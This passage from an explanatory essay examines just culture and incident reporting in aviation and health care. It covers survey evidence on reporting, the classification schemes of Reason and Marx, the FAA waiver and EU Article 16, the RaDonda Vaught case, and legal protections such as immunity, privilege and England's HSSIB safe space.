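The European figures also show that trust is not enough to ensure full reporting. Even if all of the 16% who did not trust their airline withheld something, at least 17% of the whole sample trusted it and still withheld something. Some may have been describing an earlier employer or time. Others may have been tired or thought the event didn't matter.

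The Australian figures are harder to interpret. In *Australian Flight Crews' Trust in Voluntary Reporting Systems and Just Culture Policies*, a survey of 270 pilots, 54% lacked confidence in their organisation's just culture and had therefore failed to report or reported selectively. In the later comparison, 57% trusted it. The two figures add up to more than 100%, possibly because the researchers grouped the answers differently. The main reason the pilots gave was fear of reprisal from their employer, which a law against prosecution would not remove.

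Sieberichs and Kluge (2021), in *How Just Culture and Personal Goals Moderate the Positive Relation*, surveyed 202 German commercial pilots about reporting their own errors in performing tasks, errors in decisions, and violations of rules. They looked at fear, shame and just culture separately. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no straight-line relationship.

| | Reporting of performance errors | Reporting of decision errors | Reporting of violations |
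|---|---|---|---|
| Just culture at the airline | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Fear | −0.19 | −0.21 | −0.42 |
| Shame | −0.07 | 0.04 | −0.14 |
| Voluntary safety effort in general | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

More fearful pilots reported less, and the link was strongest for violations, where a pilot has most to lose. For ordinary errors the correlation was weak (−0.19), with fear accounting for about 4% of the differences in reporting between pilots. Shame had no reliable link with reporting among these pilots, although it kept some of Vijayan's laboratory workers from reporting. The best predictor of whether a pilot reported errors was whether they also did other voluntary safety work.

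Sieberichs and Kluge also found that this last link was weaker for violations at airlines with a strong just culture. Plausibly, the keenest pilots report their violations at almost any airline, and a just culture makes the most difference to the rest. But the survey took place at a single time, so it can't show whether pilots report more because they trust their airline, or come to trust it after reporting something and being treated decently.

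Air traffic controllers have had less attention than pilots. When Eurocontrol opened a voluntary scheme for reporting air traffic incidents, most of the reports came from pilots, which FlightGlobal took as a sign that fear might be inhibiting controllers. Some member states told the European Commission (2012) that people were reluctant to report because they feared prosecution or blame from their superiors. Other explanations for the low numbers of reports are possible.

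For *Whether Report?*, an American study, James Norman collected about 400 survey responses from pilots, dispatchers, controllers and maintenance staff, and then interviewed some of them. Controllers gave just culture low ratings but said they reported fairly often. They may do so because radar or a pilot would reveal many of their incidents anyway. But when Norman compared the number of reports in a national voluntary scheme with the size of each group, he estimated that controllers were under-reporting by about half and maintenance staff by about 96%. His estimate uses pilots as the standard and assumes that the other groups have as much to report, which may not be true.

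### The dispute over just culture

For *Just cultures*, the safety researcher Dominic Cooper (2023) searched academic databases for evidence that a just culture had led to more incident reports or fewer accidents, and found none. He estimated that at least 90% of the literature simply urges organisations to adopt one. He concluded that belief in just culture rests on "blind faith", and that the quality of the reporting system and consistent behaviour by managers probably matter more.

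Cooper overstates the case if he means there is no evidence. Danish reporting rose and stayed up, and the German survey, published two years before his article, found a fairly strong link between just culture and the reporting of violations. But he was asking whether a just culture causes more reporting, and neither example establishes whether it does. Denmark introduced the policy together with a legal duty and a new investigation department, and the German figures are correlations.

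He also cites a survey of South Korean nurses that found no statistically significant link between safety culture and the reporting of medication errors. This is weaker support than it sounds, because safety culture is a broad concept and a non-significant result may mean that the effect is small or that the survey was too small to detect it.

Cooper's alternative explanation has some support. All four groups in Norman's study were discouraged when they heard nothing back after filing a report, and Naviair had made a point of giving feedback. But Norman also found that a good just culture made the silence much less frustrating, so feedback and a just culture may work better together than either does alone. The evidence for Cooper's preferred remedies has the same gap, since he cites no trial in which better forms or more consistent managers raised reporting by themselves.

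An airline group could learn a good deal by choosing at random which bases get feedback first and which get protection from discipline first, though staff at different bases would talk to one another. Protection from company discipline would be easier to test than a national law against prosecution, which can't easily apply to only half the country's controllers. Company discipline is also what the Australian pilots feared most.

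### More reports and better reports

Even a clean experiment of this kind would measure only how many reports people file. That number is the number of incidents multiplied by the share that people report, so a change in either could change it. In Danish private flying, recorded runway incursions, in which an aircraft or vehicle is on a runway when it should not be, rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell each year to 9 in 2006. The administration had launched a campaign against them in autumn 2002. The rise in 2003 may mean that pilots had learned to recognise and report incursions, and the later fall that they had learned to avoid them. Christensen reasonably describes the trend as gradual improvement, but the reports would also have declined if pilots had grown tired of reporting.

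The GAIN Working Group E guide advises managers to treat a rise in reports as a healthy sign, which is sensible when reporting has been low. But if managers always read a rise as more openness and a fall as fewer incidents, they could never tell from the number of reports that the policy had failed.

The number of reports is an even poorer measure of their accuracy. Suppose a control tower has 1,000 minor incidents a year. Before it introduces protection for people who report, controllers report 100 of them, and 60 of those reports include the most important fact, such as a distracting conversation. Afterwards they report 400, and 120 include it. The safety office now has twice as many complete accounts, but the share of reports that are complete has fallen from 60% to 30%. This could easily happen if the new reports come from the controllers who were most afraid. A legal duty to report could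 have a similar effect, because a person can comply with it by writing two vague sentences.

Fear can also change which incidents people report. According to Houtman, after the Schiphol prosecution controllers reported only what they felt comfortable reporting, which meant incidents where the report would harm nobody. If so, the remaining reports were unrepresentative as well as few. Some of the Australian pilots also reported selectively rather than staying silent, and a count would include their reports as if they were complete.

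In health care, legal risk may affect what a report contains. In a study that Cooper cites, 55% of patient safety reports blamed nobody. Those that blamed someone mostly concerned incidents that might lead to a formal complaint with legal consequences. Staff may have been protecting themselves, as Cooper suggests, or those incidents may have involved clearer mistakes.

A safety office would have to compare reports with independent evidence to measure their accuracy. Naviair's investigators already collected radio and radar recordings, flight strips and interviews for each loss of separation, so they could have checked how often the first report left out or misplaced something the instruments had recorded.

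Operators can spoil such a comparison without meaning to. One American controller told Norman that he listens to the recordings before he files a report, because he doesn't trust the review committee to tell him what it finds. His reports probably match the tapes well, but an investigator who wants to know what the controller believed at the time may get an account he has already corrected using the tapes.

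## Just culture and the line between error and misconduct

An employer that adopts a just culture promises to be lenient about some kinds of conduct that its controllers report, but not others. That promise is worth little to a controller who can't tell which kind hers will be treated as.

### What the term means

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which governs incident reporting in civil aviation and is still in force, legally defines just culture. Under its definition, operators are not punished for acts, omissions or decisions that are "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. The Just Culture Manifesto, which appears in Eurocontrol's *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023), uses almost the same words. Its signatories also commit to supporting people involved in accidents and to looking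 at the whole system before the individual.

The first half of the definition means that a trainee doesn't have to meet the standard of a controller with twenty years' experience. The second half separates a just culture from a no-blame policy, under which people could report anything without being punished. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) rejected no-blame policies, arguing that a small share of unsafe acts, such as sabotage or drug use on duty, deserve punishment. He thought that a blanket amnesty would violate natural justice and that workers would not find it credible.

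The regulation's protections do not apply to wilful misconduct. They also do not apply to a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure to take the care the situation evidently required, if this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. This wording sets a high bar but leaves much open to dispute. For example, a controller who knowingly skips a check has committed a wilful violation in the ordinary sense, but it is less clear whether she is guilty of wilful misconduct.

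### Reason's questions

Reason turned the distinction into a decision tree. An employer applies it separately to each unsafe act that contributed to an accident or near miss, asking roughly these questions in order:

1. Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? If so, it may be sabotage, which is probably a matter for the police.
2. Had the person taken alcohol or an unauthorised drug? If so, they are highly culpable, though less so if they had a medical reason.
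3. Was the person knowingly breaking safe operating procedures? If so, and the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct, it is a possible reckless violation. If the procedures were not, the system induced the violation.
4. If the person was not knowingly breaking procedures, would someone comparable have done the same? If not, the employer looks for gaps in training, selection or experience. If it finds any, the system induced the error. Otherwise it is a possible negligent error.
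5. If someone comparable would have done the same, does the person have a history of unsafe acts? The error is blameless either way, but a history suggests a need for training or counselling.

The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. The employer imagines replacing the operator with someone in the same job with similar qualifications and experience. If that person would probably have behaved the same way, given how things looked at the time, blame serves no purpose. Reason also suggests asking the operator's colleagues whether they could be sure they would not have made the same kind of mistake.

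The controller in the runway example forgot the inspection vehicle and forgot to switch on the reminder. She did not intend the result, had not taken drugs or alcohol, and did not knowingly break a rule. If her colleagues admit that they could have forgotten the vehicle in the same circumstances, she passes the substitution test, and if she also has a clean record, her error is blameless.

When the error is a lapse of memory, Reason's third question is about what the person was doing at the time. Suppose a tower bans private conversation while the runway is in use, and a controller had her lapse while talking to a colleague about the next day's shifts. She already had reason to leave that conversation out of her report, and now she has another, because it makes her lapse more culpable under Reason's test.

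Now suppose the tower's manual requires controllers to scan the whole runway by eye before every take-off clearance, and the controller deliberately skipped the scan, as most of her colleagues do when traffic is heavy. If the traffic left no time for it, the rule was unworkable and the system induced the violation. If she had time, the tree classifies the skipped scan as a possible reckless violation.

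The tree never reaches the substitution test in this case, so her colleagues' habits matter only as evidence that the rule is hard to follow. But Reason also recommends the substitution test as a general guideline for judging unsafe acts. That test alone would clear her, because almost anyone in that tower would have done the same.

Other organisations have adapted these questions. Traficom, Finland's transport regulator, derived its *Decision making chart* from Reason's tree. Managers at Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, use *A Guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart* (2013) to work through four tests covering deliberate harm, foresight, substitution and personal history. The answers lead to recommended actions for both the manager and the worker.

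### Marx's three behaviours

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who helped bring just culture into American health care, sorts conduct by the choice behind it. The definitions and responses below come from Marx, in *Just Culture*:

| Behaviour | Definition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | An inadvertent slip, lapse or mistake | Console |
| At-risk behaviour | A choice that increases risk, where the person does not recognise the risk or wrongly believes it is justified | Coach |
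| Reckless behaviour | A choice to consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Sanction |

Forgetting the vehicle is human error. Skipping the scan looks like at-risk behaviour, so Marx would have the employer coach the controller, but Reason's tree might class her as possibly reckless. Marx's answer would change if she had attended a briefing the week before about a collision that followed a skipped scan, understood the danger and still skipped the scan.

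An operator knows much better than anyone else whether she recognised the risk. Her employer coaches her if she says "it never struck me as dangerous", but may sanction her if she says "I knew it was risky, but I was falling behind". The second answer is more useful to a safety investigator because it points to traffic pressure. An employer that classifies conduct by what operators were thinking gives them a reason to misdescribe what they were thinking.

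In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), Marx said that nurse managers see at-risk behaviour, rather than error or recklessness, as the biggest contributor to harm. His example of at-risk behaviour is a nurse who does not check two identifiers because she knows who the patient is. He added that breaking a policy is sometimes the right thing to do.

Marx also insists that employers should judge the choice and ignore the outcome. The controller may have skipped the scan hundreds of times before the day the attendant broke his arm, and on most of those days the choice was no better. If her managers respond only to the last time, they are responding to bad luck. To be consistent, they would have to coach everyone in the tower, including people who have never had an incident.

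Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021) notes that Marx used four categories in 2001, including knowing violations, and five in 2019. An employer using the 2001 list would probably have called the skipped scan a knowing violation.

### The American waiver

Since 1975, the FAA has run a safety reporting programme in which reports go to NASA, because people were unlikely to confess to their own regulator. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (FAA, 2021) sets out the current terms. NASA returns the strip of the form with the reporter's name, normally keeps no copy, and removes identifying details from the rest. The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports, and it states that NASA has never breached their confidentiality.

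The FAA can still learn of a violation in some other way, for instance from radar. It may then make a formal finding against the person, but it will not fine them or suspend their certificate if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competency.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
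- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

In the 1990s version that Reason quotes, the 10 days always ran from the violation, so the present rule gives more time to someone who notices a mistake late. But the finding of a violation still stands, so someone who benefits from the waiver can't rely on it again for five years.

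Reason thought the formula appeared to work. NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 2,000 by the mid-1990s. Some of that growth may reflect prudence more than openness, since filing a report is an easy way for pilots to protect themselves from a penalty after any doubtful event. To get the waiver, a pilot has to prove with NASA's receipt that a report exists, but the FAA never reads it. The waiver therefore gives no extra reward for a complete report, though it also gives the pilot little reason to hold anything back.

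But NASA passes reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, and reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, with the names still attached. American rules treat a broken arm aboard an aircraft as a serious injury, which would make the runway incident an accident. Eligibility for the waiver therefore depends partly on the outcome, contrary to Marx's principle of ignoring it. A pilot whose mistake led to the same hard braking could have qualified if the attendant had been wearing a seat belt.

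An American controller probably could not use the waiver, because it does not apply to controllers covered by the Air Traffic Safety Action Program, a separate scheme with its own terms.

It is also hard to know what counts as inadvertent. A law firm's article, Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, describes a case in which the NTSB, which hears appeals against FAA penalties, upheld a judge's finding that an airman's conduct had been neither deliberate nor inadvertent. An airman can therefore break a rule without meaning to, report it on time and still lose the waiver.

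### Article 16 in Europe

In Europe the controller would have to report the incident within 72 hours. Article 16 of the European Union regulation sets out the protections she gets in return.

Her employer may not penalise her on the basis of what she reported. It may share her name only with the staff who handle reports, unless an investigation makes wider disclosure absolutely necessary. It must also write internal just-culture rules after consulting staff representatives. People she mentions have the same protection from the employer, which addresses part of the loyalty problem. If she writes that a supervisor asked her to cover a second position, the employer can't punish him because of her report. But he loses that protection if he had his own duty to report the event and deliberately didn't.

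States must keep names out of their national databases. They may not use a report in disciplinary or administrative proceedings against its writer or anyone it mentions, and they may not bring proceedings over inadvertent breaches of the law that they learn about only from a report. Each state must designate a body to hear complaints from staff whose employers ignore the rules.

The protections against proceedings and penalties do not cover the wilful misconduct and serious disregard described above. National criminal law takes precedence over the ban on proceedings, and injured people can still sue. States may offer more protection, as Denmark did with its 2001 law. Britain kept the article after leaving the EU. Its version, *Protection of the information source*, has the same exceptions but gives the state's duties mainly to the Civil Aviation Authority.

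The ban on proceedings covers only what the authorities would not otherwise have known. In the runway example, the airline's crew would also report the incident, so the ban would not help the controller. The authorities still could not use her own report against her in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. By contrast, a pilot needs the American waiver only when the FAA has learned of the violation from someone else.

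Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting supports the European rule, which waives a penalty only if nobody would have imposed it without the report. But an operator deciding whether to report often doesn't know what else the authorities will find, so the American rule may reassure her more.

A 2021 European Commission evaluation, cited in *Procedural justice for all* (Woodlock, 2022), found significant shortcomings in how some states had met the duty to designate a body for complaints.

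### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who wrote the book *Just Culture*, has made the best-known objection to all of these schemes. He argues that people should ask who gets to draw the line between error and misconduct, rather than where it lies.

His argument starts from the claim that people decide whether an act was culpable afterwards, when they already know how it turned out. Investigators can't discover culpability in the act itself, as they could discover the speed of an aircraft. A vehicle on the runway seems a much more obvious risk to a manager reading about a near-collision than it did to a controller who had forgotten it was there.

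According to the preamble of the European regulation, states should not take officials to court over decisions about incident reports that look wrong only with hindsight. The exceptions that apply to pilots and controllers contain no such warning about hindsight.

Marx favours drawing a line, but he concedes that an organisation can't simply proclaim what is reckless, because that depends on the local culture. Everyone would consider a surgeon reckless for not scrubbing before an operation, yet doctors on their rounds skipped hand-washing about half the time and nobody even coached them. The risk to patients may differ, but the difference in response also reflects what colleagues have got used to.

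Whoever draws the line between error and misconduct has power over the person who reported. Reason quotes a British Airways policy that reserved discipline for risks that, "in the Company's opinion", no reasonably prudent employee would have taken. The company therefore judged cases in which its own training or rosters might have been at fault.

People also disagree about what discipline is appropriate. Woodlock describes a survey by Cromie and Bott of staff at an aircraft maintenance company with six sites in Europe and North America. The staff generally took just-culture principles into account, but those at the North American sites proposed harsher discipline than those in Europe, and junior staff proposed harsher discipline than experienced staff. Marx found very different views in hospitals about what should happen when a doctor or a nurse failed to wash their hands.

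Dekker concludes that people who report can't know which side of the line they will fall on, and so can't safely be open. That is too strong for ordinary errors, since the controller in the earlier calculation reports as long as she thinks the chance of someone using her report against her is below 18%. If she forgot the vehicle and her employer has a decent record, she might put that chance at 3%.

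If she skipped the scan, she might put it at 40%, and the objection is much more convincing. Reason's tree and Marx's scheme classify her differently, the European exceptions might or might not apply to her, and the American waiver would not cover a pilot who did something similar. Yet a safety office badly needs to hear about routine shortcuts, because a tower where most controllers skip the scan will eventually have another incident.

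### Independent review, advance criteria and repair

One reply to Dekker is to have someone other than the employer, such as a separate review panel, decide whether an act was error or misconduct. This would remove the most obvious conflict of interest, though the panel's members would still judge with hindsight.

Eurocontrol has tried to influence prosecutors in a similar way. In 2018, representatives of its member states endorsed a model policy under which prosecutors would pursue only gross negligence and wilful misconduct, as far as national law allows. According to *Just Culture* (Licu, Cioponea and Shorrock, 2023), controllers and pilots from 36 countries have also attended a course that trains them to advise prosecutors. An expert who has worked in a tower is better placed than a lawyer to apply the substitution test. But attendance figures don't show whether the course has changed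 prosecutors' decisions.

A fair procedure may matter to people even when they can't predict the result. In Woodlock's survey of licensed maintenance engineers in Norway, Sweden and Portugal, support for the rules and the authorities was more closely associated with how fair the engineers thought the procedures were than with their fear of legal consequences. This is encouraging for independent review, although people who support the authorities may still not tell them everything.

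Woodlock reports that Dekker and Hugh Breakey also criticise many just-culture programmes for treating existing rules as legitimate and investigating only who broke them. If a controller cannot do the required runway scan in heavy traffic, even an independent panel that applies the rule faithfully will treat the controller unjustly.

Another reply is to settle the criteria in advance. A tower could announce that it will coach anyone who reports skipping a scan for the first time, whatever the result. This would help more than a general promise to be fair, because the controller could look up her own case. But the managers would have to keep to it after a fatal collision, under press scrutiny. Marx warns that enforcing a strict rule is also hard, since staff soon notice if a hospital calls a practice reckless and then tolerates it.

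Organisations don't always follow the criteria they have adopted. ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, observes in *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior* that leaders can often define the three behaviours correctly while their personnel policies still set out an unjust disciplinary process. Tony Licu, Eurocontrol's head of safety, has made a different complaint, that flow diagrams and substitution tests can make fairness needlessly complicated.

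Supporters of restorative approaches, including Dekker, would instead begin by asking who has been hurt, what those people need and who should provide it. The controller might meet the flight attendant, explain what happened and apologise. Her employer might pay for his treatment and ask her to help redesign the reminder. In many cases nobody would then need to decide whether she had been negligent.

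That is attractive for minor incidents, where both sides may get more from a conversation than from a disciplinary hearing. But an agreement between the controller, the attendant and the tower doesn't bind a prosecutor. And if she had been drunk, someone would still have to decide whether she could go back to work, which would mean drawing the line between error and misconduct again.

### What injured people can reasonably ask

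The flight attendant never agreed that the controller should receive leniency in exchange for giving the employer information. He may want compensation, an explanation or a public finding that someone wronged him, and an assurance that the tower's staff have learned from the incident gives him none of these.

Compensation is the easiest of these to separate from blame. Marx points to New Zealand, where injured patients claim from a public accident scheme instead of suing their doctors, and can report a doctor to the regulator if they think he was reckless. Under such a scheme, the attendant could be paid without proving that the controller was careless.

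Accountability is harder to provide inside the industry than in court. A court has an independent judge, a public hearing, a defence lawyer and a route of appeal, while a company's review panel may have none of them. Dekker's worry about who draws the line is therefore also a reason to let courts draw it sometimes. Otherwise an airline or hospital could class its own failures as honest mistakes and no one outside could overrule it.

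Courts can also be unreasonable about error, holding people to a standard that nobody can always meet. Legitimate accountability doesn't require this. In the 1978 British case *Alidair v Taylor*, Lord Denning ruled that in some jobs a single failure to meet a very high standard of skill is enough to justify dismissal. Reason called this a "hang them all" judgement, because every pilot will fall short of such a standard at some point.

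### RaDonda Vaught

On 26 December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, could not find a sedative called Versed in the automated medicine cabinet and overrode the system (Fortune, 2022). She took out vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles, and gave it to Charlene Murphey, who died the next day. The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses (AACN, 2022) states that Vaught immediately reported the error to her supervisors and took responsibility.

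The state nursing board revoked RaDonda Vaught's licence, according to *Should Medical Errors Result in Jail Time* on the nursing blog AJN Off the Charts. Prosecutors charged her with reckless homicide and abuse of an impaired adult. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of the abuse charge and of criminally negligent homicide, a lesser offence than reckless homicide, according to Watt (2022), *RaDonda Vaught’s Criminal Prosecution and Its Implications for Medical Errors*. She received three years' supervised probation, according to NurseJournal's *RaDonda Vaught Sentenced to 3 Years Supervised Probation*.

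Vaught did several things wrong, and some were more blameworthy than others. Her lawyer said that nurses at the hospital often overrode the cabinet at the time. If so, a comparable nurse might well have done the same, and Marx would probably call the override at-risk behaviour.

The next mistake is harder to excuse. LDM Law's *The Criminal Prosecution of Medical Errors* (2022) notes that the vial carried the drug's name in large type, and that she had to look straight at a cap reading "Warning: Paralyzing Agent" to draw up the dose. It seems she did not take in either. Marx would class that as human error, but many nurses would say they would have noticed, and under Reason's decision tree an act that fails this substitution test may be negligent.

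Vaught then left the radiology department without monitoring Murphey's response. That was a choice, and judging it fairly depends on what she believed she had injected and what the hospital expected of nurses after giving a sedative. Vaught maintained that working conditions had contributed to the mistake, according to *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction* in Becker's Hospital Review.

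The tests lead to different conclusions about whether the nurse deserved punishment. Recklessness requires knowingly taking an unjustified risk, and the jury convicted her of negligence instead, so Marx's scheme gives no clear grounds for punishing her on the main charge. Under the European wording, which applies only to aviation, a tribunal could plausibly have found that she seriously disregarded an obvious risk. A nurse in her position could not have predicted how others would classify her actions. But Murphey's death and the missed warnings make it hard to argue that an internal review would have been enough.

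LDM Law reports that patient-safety and nursing groups believed her candour had helped to convict her. Four days after the conviction, the critical-care nurses' association predicted that the verdict would harm timely and honest reporting. In June 2022 Gabe Wardi, a critical care specialist in San Diego, told Fortune that a sizeable percentage of nurses had changed how they practised to protect themselves. That is one doctor's impression, and it concerns how nurses treat patients more than whether they report mistakes.

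These statements don't show whether nurses became less willing to report errors. A hospital group could compare its reports of medication errors before and after March 2022, but staff shortages and the pandemic were changing the number of errors and the time nurses had to report them. Records from the medicine cabinets might help, because they show which drug a nurse took out. A researcher could compare that with the prescription to find some errors, whether or not anyone reported them. If the share of those errors that nurses reported fell after the verdict, and fell further in Tennessee than elsewhere, the association's prediction would have some solid support.

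## Immunity, confidentiality and privilege for statements

Just-culture policies govern how an employer treats a mistake, while other rules govern who may read or use the controller's account of it. She will care most about these other rules if she doubts that anyone will class her mistake as honest.

### Six kinds of protection

Nobody knows who made an anonymous report, while the recipient of a confidential one knows and promises not to tell. In *Drawing the Line*, a paper on reporting in Dutch aviation, Hudson points out that anonymous reports are open to mischief and that investigators usually can't go back to the writer with questions. A well-run confidential scheme lets them ask. Anonymity would not help the controller much, since everyone in the tower knows who cleared the airliner.

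Use immunity bars prosecutors from using a person's statement against that person. Suppose the controller tells an inquiry that she was talking to a colleague about shifts when she forgot the vehicle. A prosecutor could not read her words to a jury, but could find the colleague and call him as a witness. Derivative-use immunity also excludes evidence that the statement led to, so the prosecutor could not use the colleague's testimony either, unless he had been found some other way. Under immunity from prosecution for the act, nobody could try her for giving the clearance, however strong the other evidence was.

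Safety privilege attaches to the statement itself, so it applies even if the person who wants the statement is suing someone else entirely.

| Protection | Employer | Regulator | Civil court | Prosecutor | Press | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Hides the name | Hides the name | Hides the name | Hides the name | Hides the name | Working out the speaker from the details |
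| Confidentiality | Blocks | Depends on the promise | Yields to a court order | Yields to a court order | Blocks | Leaks, court orders and stated exceptions |
| Use immunity | Open | Open | Open | Blocks the statement | Open | Leads from the statement, and all other evidence |
| Derivative-use immunity | Open | Open | Open | Blocks the statement and its leads | Open | Evidence from an independent source |
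| Immunity from prosecution | Open | Open | Open | Blocks the charge | Open | Discipline, loss of licence, damages |
| Safety privilege | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks, unless a judge overrides it | Blocks, unless a judge overrides it | Usually blocks | Fresh interviews, recordings, physical evidence |

Real laws mix these usual forms. Europe's Article 16 works like use immunity against employers and regulators, and Denmark's 2001 law combined use immunity with confidentiality.

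Derivative-use immunity can make a later trial very difficult. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors who charge someone after compelling that person's testimony must prove that their evidence came from an independent source. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress on live television under this kind of immunity. A jury later convicted him on three counts, but in 1990 an appeals court set the convictions aside because hearing his testimony might have influenced what witnesses said at his trial.

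### The international rules

Two annexes to the international convention on civil aviation set out protections for records and reports, and both take effect through national law. Annex 13 covers accident investigations, and its list of protected records includes witness statements, cockpit recordings, medical information and the investigators' own opinions. Annex 19 covers safety management, including the incident reports that operators file when there is no accident investigation.

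Under Annex 13, a country may release a protected record for a purpose other than investigation only if an authority it has chosen, often a court, decides that the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. ICAO added an appendix to the annex to help countries write their laws and help authorities apply this balancing test. When someone wants a record for a trial or disciplinary case, the authority first asks whether an important fact could be established without it. If not, the authority weighs considerations such as why the record was made, whether the person it concerns consents, whether the authority could limit who sees it, and whether the evidence points to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The authority also records the reasons for its decision.

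The first step, the test of necessity, gives the controller least protection for facts that only she can supply. A prosecutor doesn't need her interview to prove that she gave the clearance, because the radio recording proves it. But her interview may be the only evidence of the conversation about shifts, and to keep that part protected she has to rely on the weighing that follows.

Annex 19 similarly allows an authority to release a report if the facts suggest gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime. The authority may also release it if justice or safety requires this and the benefit outweighs the likely effect on future reporting.

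According to a 2020 presentation on SKYbrary, the balancing test is not meant to prevent the administration of justice. The presentation also gives a worldwide implementation rate of 48.91% for an ICAO audit question on whether a country's main legislation keeps cockpit recordings from being made public or used for other purposes. The question doesn't cover witness statements, but the rate suggests that many countries had not written even the best-known protection into law.

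### American civil and military investigations

The US Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil action for damages. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) narrows this ban to the Board's own report, which contains the probable cause, and does not apply it to an investigator's factual report.

Litigants still argue about the boundary. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech.*, one side relied on an NTSB report and argued that it used only the factual findings. The judge still struck out the report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report and Expert Opinion That Relied on It*. In the Northern District of Illinois' *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (1991), General Electric and United Airlines also asked the judge, before trial, to keep the NTSB's report from the jury.

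The ban does not apply to criminal trials, and it does not make witness interviews secret. The NTSB normally publishes transcripts or summaries of its interviews in a public file, so anyone, including a prosecutor, can read what a controller told investigators.

The US military promises witnesses much more protection. In *Machin v. Zuckert* (1963), the D.C. Circuit recognised a privilege for what witnesses tell Air Force crash investigators. The investigators could not compel anyone to testify, so they promised witnesses that their statements would be used only for flight safety and would stay inside the Air Force. The court did not extend the privilege to the factual findings of mechanics who had given technical help, according to The Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege*.

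The US Supreme Court considered this privilege in *United States v. Weber Aircraft* (1984). In October 1973 the engine of an F-106B failed in flight, and the pilot, Captain Richard Hoover, was badly hurt when he ejected. The Air Force ran two inquiries. One took evidence under oath for use in litigation and discipline, and its record was public. The other was for safety, and its witnesses were not under oath and were promised confidentiality.

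Hoover then sued the companies behind his ejection equipment. Two of them wanted the statements that he and the airman who had rigged his parachute had given to the safety inquiry. Under *Machin*, they could not get these through discovery, the process by which parties demand evidence before a trial, so they asked under the Freedom of Information Act instead. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against them. The act exempts internal documents that a litigant could not normally obtain from an agency, and the justices thought it would be absurd to let people use the act to avoid the privilege.

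### Answers an employer compels

A different protection applies when a public employer orders someone to talk. In the 1960s, New Jersey investigated police officers for fixing traffic tickets. Investigators warned each officer that his answers could be used against him, and that he could refuse to incriminate himself but would lose his job if he refused. The officers answered, and prosecutors used their answers to convict them. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967), the Supreme Court overturned the convictions because officers who had to choose between incriminating themselves and losing their jobs had not answered freely.

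*Garrity* gives use immunity for compelled answers, and many courts also exclude evidence derived from them. The employer can still discipline the employee for what the answers reveal. The rule comes from limits on government power, so it covers a controller who works for the FAA but probably not one who works for a private company at a contract tower.

### Protected statements in health care

Under the American Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, hospitals can send safety information to specialist outside bodies called patient safety organisations. Material that a hospital gathers for that purpose is privileged in civil, criminal and administrative proceedings. A judge may release it for a criminal trial after examining it privately and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere. Employers may not punish someone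 for reporting such information in good faith.

The privilege does not cover medical records or documents that the hospital keeps for other reasons. If RaDonda Vaught's hospital had collected her account of the fatal injection in this way, investigators could still have used the patient's chart and the log from the medicine cabinet.

In England, the *Health and Care Act 2022* protects statements to the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients without assigning blame. Under this protection, known as "safe space", HSSIB must not disclose protected material, which is almost anything it holds for an investigation that has not already lawfully become public. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses such material commits an offence if they know or suspect that the disclosure is prohibited. Police and regulators cannot use their powers under other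 laws to demand or seize the material from HSSIB.

HSSIB's *Sharing information* lists four exceptions to the ban on disclosing protected material: safety risks, orders of the High Court, the needs of investigations, and the investigation or prosecution of offences. The exception for offences is meant for offences against the scheme itself, such as lying to an investigator. Someone who wants a nurse's statement for an ordinary criminal case has to persuade the High Court that the interests of justice outweigh the damage to future investigations and patient safety. HSSIB can also publish protected material in its own report after applying a similar test.

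In May 2026 the government proposed abolishing HSSIB and moving its work to the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the regulator that inspects and can prosecute English health providers. It promised to keep safe space by barring the investigators from passing protected material to the rest of the CQC. According to Patient Safety Learning, the CQC warned MPs that its regulatory arm might ask a court to admit a report while its investigators opposed the request. The government dropped the plan in October, and the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet says that HSSIB will keep its current legal status. The bill was before the House of Lords in mid-November, according to Weightmans' *Health Bill 2026* (2026).

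### The controller in two countries

Suppose the runway incident leads to a criminal investigation, and the controller has admitted to several people that she had been talking about shifts. Whether a prosecutor could use the admission depends on whom she told and where.

| Where she made the admission | American prosecutor | English prosecutor |
|---|---|---|
| Interview with safety investigators | Could read it in the NTSB's public file and try to use it | Would need an order from the High Court |
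| Incident report | Might get it; NASA passes accident reports to the NTSB and FAA with names attached | Might get it, because criminal law takes precedence over Article 16 |
| Answers her employer compelled | Could not use them against her if she works for the FAA | Might get them, though a judge can exclude evidence that would make a trial unfair |
| Police interview | Could use it if she chose to talk | Could use it if she chose to talk |
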